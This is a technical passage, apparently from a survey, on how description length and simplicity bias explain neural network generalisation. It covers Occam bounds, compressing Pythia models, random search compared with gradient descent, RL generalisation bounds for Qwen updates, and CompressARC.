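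A high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap is partly to be expected, because the regret partly measures the gap. The network's loss on each block of labels is measured before it trains on that block. The regret is the sum of these losses minus the final training loss, so it is close to a sum of generalisation gaps at smaller sample sizes. It is still a useful measure because it needs no separate test data.

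Finzi and colleagues used the same subtraction to estimate how much information Pythia models absorb from their training text. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while a file that stores 4 bits per parameter grows in direct proportion to that number. For the Pythia models, the file was still the shorter description, but the estimate should fall below the file size once models reach 20 to 30 billion parameters. Beyond that, the complexity per token would keep falling as models grow. The argument assumes that the final model's code for the text is the shortest possible one, so it is not a proof.

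### Why some networks are easier to compress

Urdshals and colleagues link compressibility to the learning coefficient, which governs the length of their two-part code. When a network has a low coefficient, many networks with similar weights predict almost as well, so rounding its weights is likely to produce one of them.

They tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training, by measuring how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated coefficient were generally harder to compress. With rounding, the relationship between the coefficient and the number of bits was nearly linear over much of training. Since nobody can calculate the true coefficient of a large language model, this agreement also supports the estimates. The result connects two measures of complexity but does not show that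 either one controls the error on new text.

Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to round if the loss around the trained weights curves sharply in only a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. They measured the curvature of Pythia models and found that it falls off quickly enough from one direction to the next to meet this condition, but they could not explain why training produces weights with this property.

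## Why would ordinary training find a simple solution?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the training loss, without measuring description length. It may still tend to find simple functions, because far more weight settings compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Experiments on small networks support this explanation, although gradient descent does better than choosing at random among networks that fit the data when there is little of it. Another proposed explanation is weight decay, which keeps weights small. In some networks, the smallest weights correspond to the shortest program.

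### Many weight settings for each simple function

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) uses a toy programming language to show how a uniform choice of parameters can favour simple functions. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, but the computer stops reading at the first end marker. If a function takes 20 bits to write, including the marker, the other 980 bits can be anything, so a random string computes this function with probability at least 2^−20. A function that takes 900 bits may have a probability of only about 2^−900. Uniform sampling therefore gives these functions the weights that a code-based prior would assign, without any built-in preference for short programs.

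The preference applies only to functions, because individual strings are all equally probable. It also depends on the redundancy, so short programs lose their advantage if we instead draw uniformly from all valid programs of up to 1,000 bits with nothing after the end marker.

Neural networks have a similar redundancy. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect, so a huge number of weight settings compute the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued for this explanation in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They also found that two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, reached particular functions about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the training data would. But researchers could not change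 the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success.

### Changing the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the preference for simplicity. Their networks take seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. A function is therefore a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a compressor that exploits repeated patterns could make its list. They then drew random weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network with 40 units in each hidden layer.

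With standard weights, the probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), a random network would be about 65,000 (2^16) times as likely to have a complexity of 100 as a complexity of 20.

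To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used the tanh activation function and raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to as much as 8. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

They trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Since 2^64 functions fit the training data, a learner that chooses among them uniformly at random does no better than guessing. The networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak bias when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.

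In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion, as the finite-class bound from ERM theory predicts. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit passed the true function's complexity, because this network rarely found complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

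Mingard and colleagues also roughly predicted which functions training would find, without simulating gradient descent. They multiplied the probability that a random network has complexity K by the probability that a low-error function of that complexity fits m examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The predictions captured the main pattern in 1,000 training runs, for both the strong and the weak bias. This supports the view that the architecture and initial weights account for much of what training finds in these small networks.

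The evidence from images is less direct because the networks were too large for the same calculation. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse when their initial weights had a wider spread. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from what makes one network better than another. They think that SGD adds useful biases of its own, especially by learning features, and that these biases probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

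### A guarantee for randomly drawn networks

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random network that fits the data usually generalises if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Their learner uses "guess and check": it draws random weights until the network labels every training example correctly. Let p be the probability that a single draw computes the true function exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is then at most ε if

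m ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The search would reach the true function after about 1/p draws on average, so it usually stops by then. The draws do not depend on the data, so the candidates behave like a finite class of about 1/p hypotheses fixed in advance, and the finite-class bound for perfect fits applies. The stopping point does depend on the data, but allowing for this adds only a small term to the bound.

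To bound p, suppose each parameter has Q possible values, including zero, and each unit has an adjustable scale and bias. A wide network computes the same function as the narrow one if some of its units copy the narrow network and the rest have a scale and bias of zero. All the other weights can be anything. This gives

ln(1/p) ≤ (weights in the narrow network + 2 × units in the wide network) × ln Q.

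For example, take networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers and one output, and let Q = 4. The wide network has 1,000 units in each hidden layer and the narrow one has 10.

| Learner | Examples for a true risk of at most 10%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Any perfect fit among narrow networks | 16,000 |
| Random perfect fit among wide networks, with scales | 71,000 |
| Random perfect fit among wide networks, without scales | 167,000 |
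| Any perfect fit among wide networks | 15.3 million |

The wide network has about 1.1 million parameters, but a random fit needs only a few times as many examples to generalise as the narrow class does. The theorem also implies that the share of fitting networks that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A training method that generalises badly must then favour a very small part of weight space. This does not hold for every kind of model, because in Burla and Livni's convex problem all sufficiently close fits fail, including random ones.

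The condition that a narrow network generates the labels is hard to check. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with a test error of about 25% on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would match this error if a network with 5% of its width and about 159,000 parameters could produce the labels. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. Their main theorem also assumes noiseless labels. Their extension to noisy labels needs many more examples, with the number growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

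### Does generalisation need gradient descent?

If simple functions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, random search should generalise about as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did, and called this explanation the volume hypothesis. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with different initial weights and a different treatment of the loss, and found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) generalised better. Making the networks wider improved the results for SGD but not for random search.

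These experiments used at most a few dozen examples, because random search quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. A random function fits 32 two-class labels with a probability of about one in 4 billion. For 600 images in ten classes, the probability is 10^−600. A random network is more likely than this to fit real labels, but not by enough to make the search feasible.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger samples by estimating how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight was either 1 or −1. Their method is a random walk:

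1. Flip a few weights and measure the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change if the new combination of accuracies has a lower estimated count than the old one. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new one.
3. Raise the estimated count of the current combination slightly, which makes the walk less likely to return to it.

Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The slowest run took 645 hours. The table shows the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all the training images, alongside that of a network with the same architecture trained by gradient descent.

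| Training images | Digits, random fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), which used more data and found that typical networks that fit the training data often matched or beat those trained with SGD.

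The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage. On the digits, as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600, gradient descent's lead over the random fit fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the random fit went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead across the three architectures tested, so the experiment does not show that the advantage disappears.

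*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. The paper studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner tries to recover a table of numbers from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table has low rank, meaning a few patterns determine all its entries. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices, one for each layer.

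As the layers become wider, random search eventually does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. This happens because the product of very wide random matrices has nearly independent entries, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the table. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds on such problems, and Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which random search does worse.

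Depth has the opposite effect. With linear layers and suitably normalised random weights, random search generalises perfectly in the limit of many layers. A product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single pattern, which suits a low-rank table.

The theorem about width is consistent with the guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues. The sample size their guarantee requires grows with the number of units, so for any fixed sample, the guarantee stops applying once the network is wide enough.

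### Do small weights mean short programs?

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for one kind of network, the smallest possible weights correspond to the shortest possible program.

The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and add a position to their working memory each time. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute the function f. Then

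N(f) / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Similar results hold for other powers of the weights.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so a network whose squared weights sum to N has at most n = N/δ² nonzero weights. Once the unused units are removed, a program can list each nonzero weight's position in about log₂ n bits and its value in a few more. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network. The program is about n log₂ n bits long, so K(f) cannot be much larger than this.

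The other half turns a program into a network. The network stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large matrix of mostly zeros. Each nonzero weight can encode almost log₂ K(f) bits because there are so many possible arrangements. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry, and the rest of the network runs the stored program.

The two sides converge slowly. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but storing the program alone takes about 375,000 with the matrix size chosen in the proof.

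Musat derives an Occam bound that depends on the size of the weights rather than the number of parameters. He also shows that minimising the training loss plus a weight penalty of the right strength compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code. The right strength depends on the length of that code, which the person training the model doesn't know.

The result covers only global optima, the best solutions that exist. It does not show that gradient descent with weight decay finds them, nor does it support the volume hypothesis for these networks. In Musat's analysis, as looped transformers with independently drawn weights grow larger, either almost none have small weights or almost none ever produce any output.

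For ordinary networks without loops, Musat cites a related theorem about residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Jacot proved in 2025 that the smallest weights with which such a network can approximate a function limit the size of the smallest logic circuit that approximates it, and vice versa. A small circuit is a stronger form of simplicity than a short program, because a short program may run for an impractically long time, while a circuit takes at most one step per gate.

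### Simplicity in the data

A preference for simple functions helps only if a simple function explains the data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) proves a generalisation guarantee for data whose labels come from a short program. It shows how to translate such a program into a neural network with a description of at most s bits, where s depends on the program. Because this network fits the data perfectly, the network with the shortest description that does so also has a description of at most s bits.

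The argument of Blumer and colleagues then applies. Few networks have descriptions this short, so with enough examples, the shortest one that fits them is unlikely to differ much from the true program. The guarantee also covers networks that fit the examples and have slightly longer descriptions than the translation, but it does not show that training finds any of these networks.

### When the usual penalties reject an exact solution

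Experiments on artificial languages suggest that standard training objectives can favour complicated approximations over simple, exact solutions. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small networks that already predicted each language's next symbol with the correct probabilities, then continued the search under different penalties. Under a suitable objective, the search should keep the exact solution or replace it with an equally good one.

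An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. The MDL penalty counts the bits needed to describe the network, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes fewer bits to describe than 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, but L1 and L2 penalise 0.1 more because it is larger.

An evolutionary search changed the weights, units and connections at random and kept the networks with better scores. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss exceeded the lowest possible loss.

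| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one type | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two types | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested additions | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Simple English sentences | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

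One value is slightly negative because the test set leaves out the longest strings. Most of the networks chosen without the MDL penalty gave at least one correct symbol a probability of zero. This would have made their loss infinite, so the researchers replaced each zero with a tiny probability. The exact percentages depend on the value they chose. The MDL penalty also shortened some of the hand-built networks. For the English sentences, the description fell from 870 bits to 414.

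Gradient descent stayed closer to the exact solutions. Abudy and colleagues could test it on only the three simplest languages, and they could not combine it with the MDL penalty, which does not change smoothly with the weights. Without a penalty, the final test loss was at most 1.0% above the optimum. With an L1 or L2 penalty, it was as much as 5.0% above, but they tried only one penalty strength. They suggest that gradient descent may generalise because it minimises the training loss imperfectly.

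These results are compatible with Musat's theorem, which applies to weights with a fixed, coarse precision and a penalty of carefully chosen strength. By contrast, a weight written as an arbitrary fraction can encode a lot of information even when its value is small.

An objective that favours simple solutions may not be enough for training to find one. Shaw and colleagues constructed a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. On an algorithmic task, it favoured a hand-built solution that was simple and generalised well. But standard training methods did not find such a solution when they started from random weights.

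### Simple rules that mislead

A simple rule can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose most seabass in the conservation project's training pictures happened to be in bright light. A rule based on brightness alone would be shorter than one that recognises the fish, and it would do well on test pictures from the same source, but it would fail if the project moved the camera somewhere darker. The Occam bound would still be correct, because it covers only new data from the original source.

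*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that shortcuts are especially likely when a simple solution appears to solve a hard problem. Evolution took millions of years to produce good vision, so a trivial rule that seems to recognise objects probably relies on superficial features of the training pictures. The paper proposes training a small network first. If it does surprisingly well, the dataset may contain a shortcut that a larger network would also learn.

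## Why can a model learn a new task from a handful of examples?

A pretrained model can learn a task from a few examples if the task can be specified in a few bits to someone who already has the model. Pretraining has already supplied most of the information, so the examples only have to supply the rest.

Suppose a language model can already perform 1,000 tasks, such as translating a word into French or giving its plural. Naming one of them takes about 10 bits. Suppose each wrong task gives the right answer on only 1% of inputs. Then a particular wrong task has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting three examples, and by the union bound the chance that at least one wrong task fits them is at most 0.1%. If the answers were yes or no, and each wrong task agreed with the right one half the time, 15 examples would bring this chance below 5%.

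Neither calculation depends on the number of weights in the model. But both assume the right task is among the 1,000. Picking out one task from 2^10,000 equally likely ones would take at least 10,000 yes-or-no answers.

### When is it fair to leave out the pretrained weights?

The Occam bound allows any code that the user fixed before seeing the training examples. The code can include a pretrained model with billions of weights, just as it can include a programming language. The sender and receiver both already have the model, so a message only has to describe the change to its weights.

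This reasoning fails if the pretraining data included the examples that the bound treats as new. A model that memorised 7,500 maths problems and their answers during pretraining would solve all of them without any update, so the description would be zero bits long. The Occam bound would then put its accuracy on new problems above 99.9%, even though it might solve none of them.

If pretraining instead included test questions, measured test accuracy would be too high. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model family that researchers often use in such experiments, is vulnerable to this problem on common maths benchmarks. Some studies had reported that random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5's scores, but such gains seldom appeared in Meta's Llama models.

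### A guarantee for models tuned by reinforcement learning

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed informative bounds for updates to Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes correct answers more probable. For maths problems, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming tasks, it runs tests on the code.

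A language model picks its words at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The measured accuracy can therefore be misleading because there are too few prompts or too few attempts at each. To handle both, Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model. They add random noise from a fixed distribution to the score of every possible next token, then choose the token with the highest total. With a suitable distribution, each token keeps exactly its usual probability. Once the prompt and the noise are fixed, so is the answer, and the proof of the Occam bound goes through almost unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

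true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers generated for each, and C is the size of the compressed update in bits. The term 2 ln C accounts for the bits used to encode the file's length. Researchers can generate as many answers as they like, so in practice the number of prompts and the size of the update determine the penalty.

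For example, with a 100-bit update, 7,500 prompts and 95% confidence, the three terms under the square root are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7. They sum to 82.2, so the penalty with very many answers per prompt is √(82.2/15,000), or 7.4 percentage points. It rises to 8.3 points with 64 answers per prompt and 14.8 with one. With 64 answers, a model that solves 90% of the training prompts would solve at least about 82% of new ones.

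Zhu and colleagues produced small updates in three steps.

1. Train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using low-rank changes with many trainable numbers.
2. Train a "student", which starts from the same pretrained model, to imitate the teacher. The student writes answers, and the teacher's probabilities give it feedback on every token. Only 3,984 numbers can change, 16 in each of 249 parts of the network.
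3. Round each number to one of five levels and compress the result with arithmetic coding.

The teacher's size does not matter, because the bound covers every possible update, however training found it. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave bounds that were 15 points lower on average.

| Domain | Training prompts | Size of the update | Penalty at 95% confidence |
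|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

Each penalty is the formula's result, with 64 answers per prompt and slightly adjusted constants, plus 2.2 points because the researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 of the prompts. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the tuned model's.

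Some of this improvement may come from learning the required format. For database queries, the training reward was 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed answer. The untuned model averaged 0.04 and the tuned model 0.64, with a guaranteed average of at least 0.56 for the tuned model. The bound does not show how much of the gain came from better queries and how much from better formatting.

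The guarantee holds for new prompts from the same source only if the training prompts were not in the pretraining data. Most of the training prompts came from public datasets older than Qwen3.5-4B, and Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the model's pretraining data included them. If it did, the proof would not apply, and the tuning may partly have brought out memorised answers.

The students also learned from 456,285 prompts, far more than a handful. With only 7,500, the penalty for the maths update would be 67 points, so a useful guarantee would require a much smaller update.

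### How small can an update be?

An update of 26 bytes can noticeably improve a language model's score on maths problems. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, the method Zhu and colleagues used for their students. TinyLoRA finds the dominant directions of each pretrained weight matrix and uses fixed random matrices to define several ways of recombining them. The trainable numbers set the strength of each recombination. Layers can share these numbers, so a single number can be enough to update the whole network.

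The researchers tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems with 7,500 training examples. Training 13 numbers by reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, these numbers take 208 bits, for which the formula above gives a penalty of about 10 points. If accuracy on the training problems was also about 91%, the guaranteed accuracy would be about 81%, but the guarantee holds only if Qwen2.5 had not seen the problems before.

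The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In another of the paper's tables, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same untuned model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. The lower starting figure may therefore partly reflect how the researchers prompted the model or read its answers.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that the update mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trainable numbers to get 95% of the benefit of full training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. The difference between Llama and Qwen could also mean that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

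Imitating worked solutions was much less effective with such small updates. It reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, whereas reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its exact wording. Imitation training counts every token equally, so the update has to store these details too. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer, all of it about correctness.

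### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

Two models can match in accuracy both before and after training, even though one already had most of the ability and the other learned it from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. This matters for safety testing because someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that the model already has but a test missed.

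The excess description length (EDL) of m training examples is

EDL = prequential code length of the labels − m × L_test,

where L_test is the final model's average loss on test data, in bits. The code starts from the pretrained model. The regret that Yang and colleagues used subtracts the final training loss instead.

On average, EDL is the sum of how much higher each earlier version of the model's loss was than the final version's. Suppose two models start with a loss of 1 bit per answer and end at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 after 10 examples, so its EDL is about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits, however many more examples follow. The second stays at 1 bit for 10,000 examples before it drops, so its EDL is about 9,000 bits. With random yes-or-no labels, a well-calibrated model has a loss of about 1 bit per label both during training and afterwards, so its EDL is about zero.

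Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if training elicits an existing ability, because later examples add little. If training teaches a new ability, they expect that EDL per example can rise at first. For example, a task may require ten separate concepts, with each training example illustrating one at random. The model then needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten, and it cannot do the whole task until it has. Learning the answer format can hide this pattern by causing an early burst of improvement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the tokens that contain the answer.

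They also summarise experiments on Llama, Qwen and smaller models, and leave the details to a companion paper. Small updates started to perform worse than full training once EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit per trainable parameter for teaching. When the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, the information it needed for the main task fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

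EDL is a measurement and gives no guarantee about new data. It can be computed only after testing the final model, and it can be negative if training makes predictions worse. Its value depends on the training method. The theory so far covers imitation of labelled examples but not reinforcement learning. A low value might mean that the model already had the ability, or that a new skill was easy to learn.

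The average information a label gives about the rule cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" and all the others predict "no". Seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits, but this happens only once in 1,024 cases. Donoway and colleagues are also wrong, then, to state that a label with little uncertainty can still provide the full 10 bits on average. One example can identify a task if its answer has many possible values, as with the 1,000 tasks above.

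### Learning inside the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues explain how in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024). They note that the usual training loss, summed over a sequence, is a prequential code length, because the model predicts each item from the ones before it. If each sequence comes from a different task, memorising one task does not help with the next, so the model with the lowest average loss is one that can work out a new task from its first few examples.

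Coin tosses show what such training produces. Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of a new coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A model then achieves the lowest possible loss by following Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of 67% after seven heads in ten tosses. If instead 90% of the training coins were fair and the rest varied as before, the best prediction after the same ten tosses would be 51%. The weights contain prior information about which tasks are likely, and the examples in the prompt update it.

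To test the theory, Elmoznino and colleagues trained small transformers on families of artificial tasks, including straight-line relationships, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. For comparison, they trained similar networks to predict the label of an example already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the examples but not generalising from them. They compressed the examples into a small summary so that the networks could not just copy the label.

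With few examples, the networks trained to predict new labels did better on every task than those trained only to fit past examples, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. When the researchers restricted the networks' answers to polynomials, those trained only to fit past examples used high-degree terms to fit the noise. With many examples in the prompt, both kinds did equally well.

The in-context learners also did better with few examples than networks trained from scratch by gradient descent, even when those networks were trained with a penalty on large weights. This comparison is less informative, because the in-context learners had already been trained on many tasks of the same kind. With many examples, the networks trained by gradient descent did as well as the in-context learners, and on Mastermind they did better. Elmoznino and colleagues attribute this to underfitting by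 the in-context learners, since a transformer processes its prompt in a single pass while gradient descent can continue for as long as necessary.

Training loss equals code length exactly, but this does not guarantee success on a new kind of task. GPT-4 (2023) did much worse at Mastermind than a small transformer trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that predicted answers according to how often they had appeared in the prompt. The evidence that in-context learning finds simple rules is also only suggestive, since it consists of the general link between compression and simplicity and these small experiments.

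### Solving a puzzle without pretraining

CompressARC learns from a single puzzle, with no pretraining. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, sometimes only two. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input in at most two guesses. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) and *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) had also applied MDL to these puzzles, using hand-built descriptions of grids.

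CompressARC starts with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 weights for each puzzle. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into the complete puzzle, including the missing output. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths:

- the bits needed to specify z, measured by how far its learned distribution has moved from a standard normal distribution;
- the bits needed to correct the network's output so that it matches the known grids.

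The missing grid needs no corrections, so the network can fill it in any way. The method assumes that the shortest description of the known grids also fills in the missing one correctly. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, it submits two grids, roughly those the network produced most often.

The network is designed so that swapping two colours, rotating the grids or reordering the examples changes the output in the same way. It therefore has no built-in bias towards red over blue or up over down. If a puzzle treats colours or directions differently, z has to contain that information, which adds to the description length. In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to their position. After training, only 4 of the 18 parts of z still held any information. Those parts encoded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with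 each direction, much as a person might describe the rule.

| Method | Training data | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | Public evaluation set |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | Public evaluation set |
| Brute-force search over rules | None | 40% | Private evaluation set |
| Network trained on ARC puzzles | ARC puzzles | 40.3% | Public evaluation set |
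| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% | Semi-private evaluation set |

CompressARC also solved 34.75% of the benchmark's training puzzles, which are easier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition based on the benchmark, lists it as the third-placed paper. The o3 result dates from 2024, so pretrained models had largely solved this version of the benchmark before CompressARC appeared. The method is interesting because it needs so little data.

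The result suggests that compression can replace some pretraining, but no guarantee applies to it. Liao and Gu acknowledge that their code leaves out the network's weights. At 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights take about 1.2 million bits, while the largest grid, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, takes fewer than 3,000. The network could therefore store the whole puzzle in its weights without increasing the code length that training minimises. The Occam bound applies only if the code includes the weights, and including them would make the bound vacuous.

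CompressARC also had another kind of prior information, because Liao and Gu used the benchmark's training puzzles to design the network. They believe that particular layers give it particular abilities. It can fill in gaps, crop grids and join dots with lines, but it cannot count, rotate shapes or plan a sequence of moves. The standard image network differs from CompressARC in its design and its training objective, so comparing the two does not show how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression and how much from its design.

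## Does simplicity explain the success, or assume it?

Simplicity explains part of the success. A preference for short descriptions can keep a learner's training error close to its true risk, whatever language the descriptions use. Low error also requires the language to suit the problem, and most accounts of neural networks assume that it does.

### Every hypothesis is short in some language

Suppose the inputs are a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. An ordinary threshold assigns 1 to every number below some cutoff and 0 to the rest, so stating it takes about 20 bits, enough to specify the cutoff. Suppose we also toss a fair coin once for each number and record the results. A "scrambled" threshold reverses the ordinary label wherever the coin landed heads. In a normal programming language, a scrambled threshold takes about a million bits, because the program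 has to contain the list of results. But in a language that reverses these labels automatically, a scrambled threshold takes about 20 bits, while an ordinary one takes about a million because the program has to undo the reversal.

The Occam bound holds for either language, provided the user chose that language before seeing the data. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a 20-bit rule that fits perfectly has a true risk of at most 1.7%, and any other 20-bit rule has a true risk at most 9.2 percentage points above its training error. The table shows the error rates when the learner picks the best-fitting 20-bit rule.

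| Rules that take 20 bits in the learner's language | The truth is an ordinary threshold | The truth is a scrambled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thresholds | 0% in training, at most 1.7% on new data | Slightly below 50% in training, about 50% on new data |
| Scrambled thresholds | Slightly below 50% in training, about 50% on new data | 0% in training, at most 1.7% on new data |

The gap is small in all four cases, but the error is low only if the language suits the true rule. A full explanation of a learner's success therefore has to account for the small gap, the low error, and the fit between the learner's bias and the world.

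The guarantee depends on how many rules are short, not on what they are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, when he called the appeal to the simplicity of individual hypotheses "only incidental", since a small class of complicated hypotheses is just as safe. In 1999 Pedro Domingos criticised the common belief that, of two models with the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower true risk. He accepted that people may want simple models for their own sake, for example because they are easier to understand.

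Ebtekar and colleagues generalise the scrambling example. For any hypothesis class and any fixed function, they reverse every hypothesis's label wherever the function equals 1. Different labellings stay different, so the class can still produce equally many on any set of points, and its VC dimension stays the same. Small weights have no special status either. In linear models, the weight vectors within one unit of any fixed point have the same guarantee as those within one unit of zero, although bounds often seem to favour weights near zero because they contain the length of the longest allowed weight vector.

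A common reply is that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains that, by the invariance theorem, Bayesian updating eventually overrides any difference between two general-purpose languages. But the languages in the threshold example differ by about a million bits, so overriding that difference could take all of the roughly one million possible inputs.

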